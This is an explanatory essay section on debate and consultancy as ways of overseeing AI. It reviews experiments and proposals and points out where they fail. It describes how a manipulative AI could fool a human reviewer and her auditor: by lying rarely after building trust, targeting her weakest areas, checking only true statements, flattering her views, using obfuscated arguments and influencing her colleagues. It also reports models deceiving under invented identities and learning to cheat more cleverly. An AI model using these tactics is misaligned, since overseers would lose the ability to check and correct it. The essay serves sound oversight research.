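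## Whether assigned dishonesty resembles real manipulation

In most of these experiments, researchers told an AI to defend a false answer. A system that manipulates the reviewer for its own ends decides for itself when to mislead her, may do so using only true statements, and may have spent months earning her trust.

Assigned lies are still a good test of the overseer. If a forged test log convinces the reviewer, it would convince her no matter whose idea the forgery was. Assigned lies are a worse test of the adviser, because the experimenter has already decided how often it misleads and on which questions, and these are things an auditor most wants to know.

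### Defending a view the AI doesn't hold

An AI that defends a wrong answer may believe it, so it isn't necessarily lying. If a model would get a fifth of two-answer questions wrong on its own, it argues sincerely in about a fifth of the sessions that researchers count as dishonest. It also argues against its own view in about a fifth of the sessions they count as honest.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured what models believed before letting them argue. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions,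 asked again, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

The models then argued both sides of these questions, in debates with each other and as lone consultants. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the arguments. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

However, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against, it tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each).

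Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this finding about people applies to AI. The judge's own opinions may explain the results more simply. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, and when the debaters spoke simultaneously it did so in 84.5% of its verdicts on average. It is a chatbot like the debaters and probably shares many of their views, for example that a personal trainer shouldn't invent certifications. If so, it would side with models defending their beliefs even if they argued worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sincerity makes an AI persuasive, or that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

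The finding about quality is harder to dismiss, because if GPT-5 also shares those views, they should have pushed its ratings in the opposite direction. An auditor who assumed the system's clearest and best-supported arguments were its most honest might therefore trust the wrong ones. Both results come from AI judges and from questions with no agreed answer, so they may not hold for people reviewing code, but they give an auditor no reason to treat a good argument as a sign of honesty.

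Speaking second was also an advantage. In some of the debates, the second debater saw the first one's argument before replying and had the last word in every round. The second debater won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six pairings of models, although each model went first equally often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without this turn order and found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because if the order is random, the last word helps the true side as often as the false one. But the order isn't random in the reviewer's daily work, where the system answers her objections and so usually has the last word.

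### When the AI chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and college-level problems with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the adviser, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. When the researchers assigned the sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But they note that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

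They therefore also looked at cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. To find these, they asked it each question directly and picked out the existing sessions in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave.

Judges believed a lone consultant about equally often whether the answer it had chosen was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at noticing when the AI had chosen wrongly and slightly worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly. Overall accuracy was still about the same in both settings on most kinds of question, and it was higher with a lone consultant on reading questions, where only the advisers could see the text.

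An invented example shows how overall accuracy can hide such a difference. The system makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true.

| | Lone adviser | Adviser and opponent |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 810 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| False claims accepted | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 820 | 820 |

The opponent halves the number of false claims that get through, but the reviewer also rejects 45 more true ones, so her accuracy stays at 82%. She would have scored 90% by accepting every claim. An auditor who cares most about false approvals has to count them separately.

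The same thing can happen over months of drift. The system might be honest and correct about 950 of 1,000 changes and lie about the other 50. At first the reviewer judges 70% of each kind correctly, so she accepts 665 of the true claims and 15 of the lies. Six months later she accepts 96% of its claims, whether true or false.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 665 of 950 | 912 of 950 |
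| Lies accepted | 15 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 91% |

The reviewer's accuracy has risen by 21 points, even though she now misses almost all of the lies, most of which she used to catch. Of the 280 additional acceptances, 247 are correct. If the auditor rechecked 20 of them at random, she would expect to find two or three errors, which could easily pass for honest mistakes.

Experiments that make an AI argue for false answers half the time measure how often people accept falsehoods, but most of them choose at random which questions the AI lies about. A manipulative system would choose those questions strategically. Suppose a code reviewer accepts 10%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 70% of false claims in five areas of the code. A test spread evenly across the areas would give an average of 40%, but a system that had learned where she is weakest would lie only in the fifth area and succeed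 70% of the time. An auditor should therefore report the results for each area and pay most attention to the worst.

The open-choice experiments don't include this kind of lie either. When Gemini defended a wrong answer there, it was defending the answer it would have given anyway, so these cases are closer to honest mistakes.

### Rewarding the AI for the side it picks

Even an AI trying to mislead people might choose true answers if they were easier to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes training an untrusted AI on this basis. The AI picks an answer and argues for it, a less knowledgeable judge estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the AI receives that probability as its reward. After training, people adopt whatever answer the AI picks.

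If the best case for the true answer would bring the judge to 0.70 and the best case for the false one to 0.55, an AI with hidden aims still scores higher by telling the truth. It would score higher by lying if the false case were more convincing. Roger accepts this, but says that anyone who knew a question was of this second kind should decide at random instead of consulting an AI.

The judge has to rate each argument as if the side had been assigned at random. If she treated the AI's choice of side as evidence, she could come to trust the AI so much that she always gave it the highest reward, and training would no longer change its behaviour.

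Roger argues that open consultancy can do better than debate when the judge's reactions are erratic. If luck affects the outcome of a single debate more than truth does, the verdict is little better than a coin toss. In open consultancy, an AI that can't predict the luck does best by picking the answer that is easier to defend on average. Roger gives a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat debate on the kind of story questions that Khan and colleagues used.

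Khan himself disputes the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. He says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. He thinks the true answer gains its advantage when the judge compares the two arguments. If the truth has no advantage when the judge hears only one adviser, an AI with hidden aims will mislead the judge at every opportunity. Roger replied that debate will probably work better for very smart AIs, but that only experiments can show when the difference starts to matter.

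Ordinary training on human ratings already provides some evidence because, as Roger notes, it is very similar to open consultancy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, such training won more approval for wrong answers but didn't push the model toward the truth. The experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues, can't settle the matter because they involved no training. Roger commented on the paper's forum version that they aren't meant to capture whether an AI trained to be convincing does best by defending what it believes.

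Rare lies are a problem here too. With credences of 0.70 and 0.55, a system that lied on one question in 1,000 would lose an average of only 0.00015 in reward per question, so training would put little pressure on it to stop. Roger expects training to eliminate such lies eventually, but says this may be too late if a few are enough to cause a catastrophe.

### True statements and partial checks

Checking facts is a defence against lies, but it works less well against an adviser who tells the truth selectively, as the prosecutor did with his investigations. A small experiment published on a forum in 2026 suggests that limited checking can even make verdicts worse.

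The experimenter had an AI write descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but could ask another model a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about whether the descriptions supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the debater arguing for the wrong answer won.

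| Checks allowed | Llama 70B as judge | Llama 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge often went wrong because the checking model was too strict. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The checking model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made an honest debater look like a liar. A better checking model might fix this.

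The smaller judge mostly made a different mistake, which is more relevant to manipulation. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater was right overall. The reviewer could make the same mistake. If the system makes ten true statements about a change and she has time to check two, both will pass, and she may feel that she has verified the whole argument. She would learn more by checking the statement that would most change her verdict if it were false, or by asking what the system left out.

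The debater assigned to lie in this experiment also seems to have lied poorly. In the first row, the larger judge could check nothing, yet it sided with the honest debater 98% of the time. In the sample debate the experimenter published, the dishonest debater admitted that the honest side's main figures were true and disputed only their importance. A system trying to win could have denied them, leaving a judge with no checks only one debater's word against the other's.

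### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Checking also fails against the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, which are so long that even the dishonest side doesn't know which step is false.

One example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into a lower half and an upper half, and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. The opponent has to guess which half to challenge. The first debater then divides that half, and they repeat this about 1,000 times until one candidate is left. The judge checks whether it divides the number. If the opponent guessed wrong at any step, the candidate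 isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater appears to be right.

The debaters in the earlier example about counting primes could see which half contained the error. The opponent here can't, though it could still win by explaining the quick test. A harder question, such as whether a redesigned program will ever lose data, may have no quick test. The opponent might know from experience that a program of that size almost certainly has a fault and still be unable to locate it.

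The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that the opponent distrusts but can't fault. A sound argument of the same length would look the same to her, so a dishonest opponent could defeat it by claiming to distrust it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails can't tell which estimates are wrong any better than the estimator can.

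The remedy works only under certain assumptions. The system might support its redesign with 1,000 independent claims, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.7%, the probability that they are all true is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. At 99.99% each, it would be about 90%. The judge can hardly tell 99.7% from 99.99% by examining a single claim, so an estimator could defeat a sound argument by making every estimate slightly too low.

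Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a good outcome only for stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the estimates change slightly. An argument with a few main claims, each supported in several ways, is more likely to be stable than a chain of 1,000 steps. They also assume that the judge is reliable about the smallest claims and that the honest AI has about as much computing power as its opponent. Their results are mathematical, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter in practice have a stable argument for the true answer. Holland and colleagues found that an AI can also use small inaccuracies in the estimates to influence the judge on unrelated matters.

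Experiments with assigned lies have mostly avoided obfuscated arguments. In the story debates, for instance, a single quotation often exposes a falsehood. A high score there shows that judges do well when the opponent can find the flaw, but the auditor's hardest cases may be those where the opponent can't find it.

### Trust built over months

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and many of the advisers lied about half the questions. People who are lied to that often soon have reason to be wary, as the quiz takers seem to have been by the later questions. But an AI system could behave exactly like an honest one for 100 proposals and then lie about the next.

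A researcher who had worked on debate experiments replied to Roger that, in practice, once a model becomes reasonably trustworthy, the people judging it may stop paying attention and defer to it too early. He suggested focusing oversight on the kinds of questions the model gets wrong, where its chance of being right is closer to 50%.

Short experiments could understate or overstate how well a lie works, because they leave out both the trust that would make a late lie more effective and the experience that might help the reviewer recognise it. To find out which matters more, the auditor could plant the same false claims in the work of two groups of reviewers, one that has used the system for six months and one that is new to it. If the experienced group accepts more of them, the effect of trust outweighs that of experience. The auditor should assign reviewers to the groups at random, since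 those who chose to keep using the system may have been more trusting to begin with.

### Questions of value

A value judgment, such as how much risk to customers' privacy is acceptable in exchange for a faster program, has no answer key. The auditor can still look for false claims and other illegitimate methods, but can't use the number of errors to estimate how much manipulation there was.

A system can also gain influence over such judgments by agreeing with people. Before some of their debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model to choose a side to defend and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own belief. In one case, they described a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often chose the side the judge seemed likely to favour, even though it contradicted their belief. They rarely argued against their belief when the researchers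 said nothing about the judge's views.

Flattery of this kind produces no drift in the reviewer's verdicts, because the system recommends only what she already thinks. But she may become more confident, trust the system more, and question it less if it later disagrees with her. The auditor could detect this by checking whether the system recommends different answers to the same question when two reviewers hold opposite opinions. An honest system might explain its answer differently to each reviewer, but it should recommend the same answer to both.

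### Why experiments may understate the danger

Most of these experiments used models whose training had rewarded honesty. Kenton and colleagues say this may handicap an AI assigned to the false side, and suggest repeating their work with models that haven't had such training. The consultancies in which GPT-4 lied clumsily are probably an example. GPT-5.2 refused to promote most conspiracy theories, which shows how it responds to a request to mislead, but a system with its own reasons for misleading people could do so without being asked.

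Ethical rules also limit experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, compares two tests of GPT-4o based on an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, hired raters placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human-written arguments. Researchers in Zurich then secretly posted the model's arguments on the forum itself, where they reached the 98th percentile. The AI posed as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, among other invented identities. The Zurich study was unethical, as Linch says, but he considers it more realistic because real manipulators wouldn't follow ethical rules either. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two tests also differed in their audiences and in how success was measured.

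Training might also teach a system to mislead without anyone intending it to. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods produce models that increasingly lie to and manipulate people to get high scores. He says that penalising cheating sometimes produces a model that cheats more cleverly. A system that learned to deceive this way would have practised on thousands of overseers, whereas the assigned liars in most experiments were only prompted to defend a given position.

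### Why experiments may overstate it

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that persuasion is unusually easy in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention, and that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and only 1.7% of the voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 voters contacted.

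Foreign influence operations have done no better, by his account. OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for propaganda covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

The election result is weak evidence, because many other things affect how people vote and an advertisement is very different from a conversation. The response rate is more convincing, since it measures the obstacle Tadepalli describes. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI's overall ability to influence people is between that of an average person and an average professional persuader.

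These arguments are much less reassuring about overseers, whose job is to read what the system writes. The reviewer also has reason to trust the system, since it is usually reliable. In these respects, her situation is closer to the experiments than to an election campaign. But compared with most people in an hour-long study, she has more expertise, more at stake, and more ways to check what the AI tells her, such as running the code or asking colleagues.

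Asking colleagues helps only if the system hasn't influenced them too. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that a powerful AI could target someone's close allies and shape almost everything that person reads, which no short conversation can reproduce. Influence over colleagues would also distort the measurement of drift. If the reviewer's verdicts moved 14 points toward the system's positions and her colleagues' verdicts moved 10 because it had been advising them too, an auditor using the colleagues as a control group would report a drift of only 4 points.
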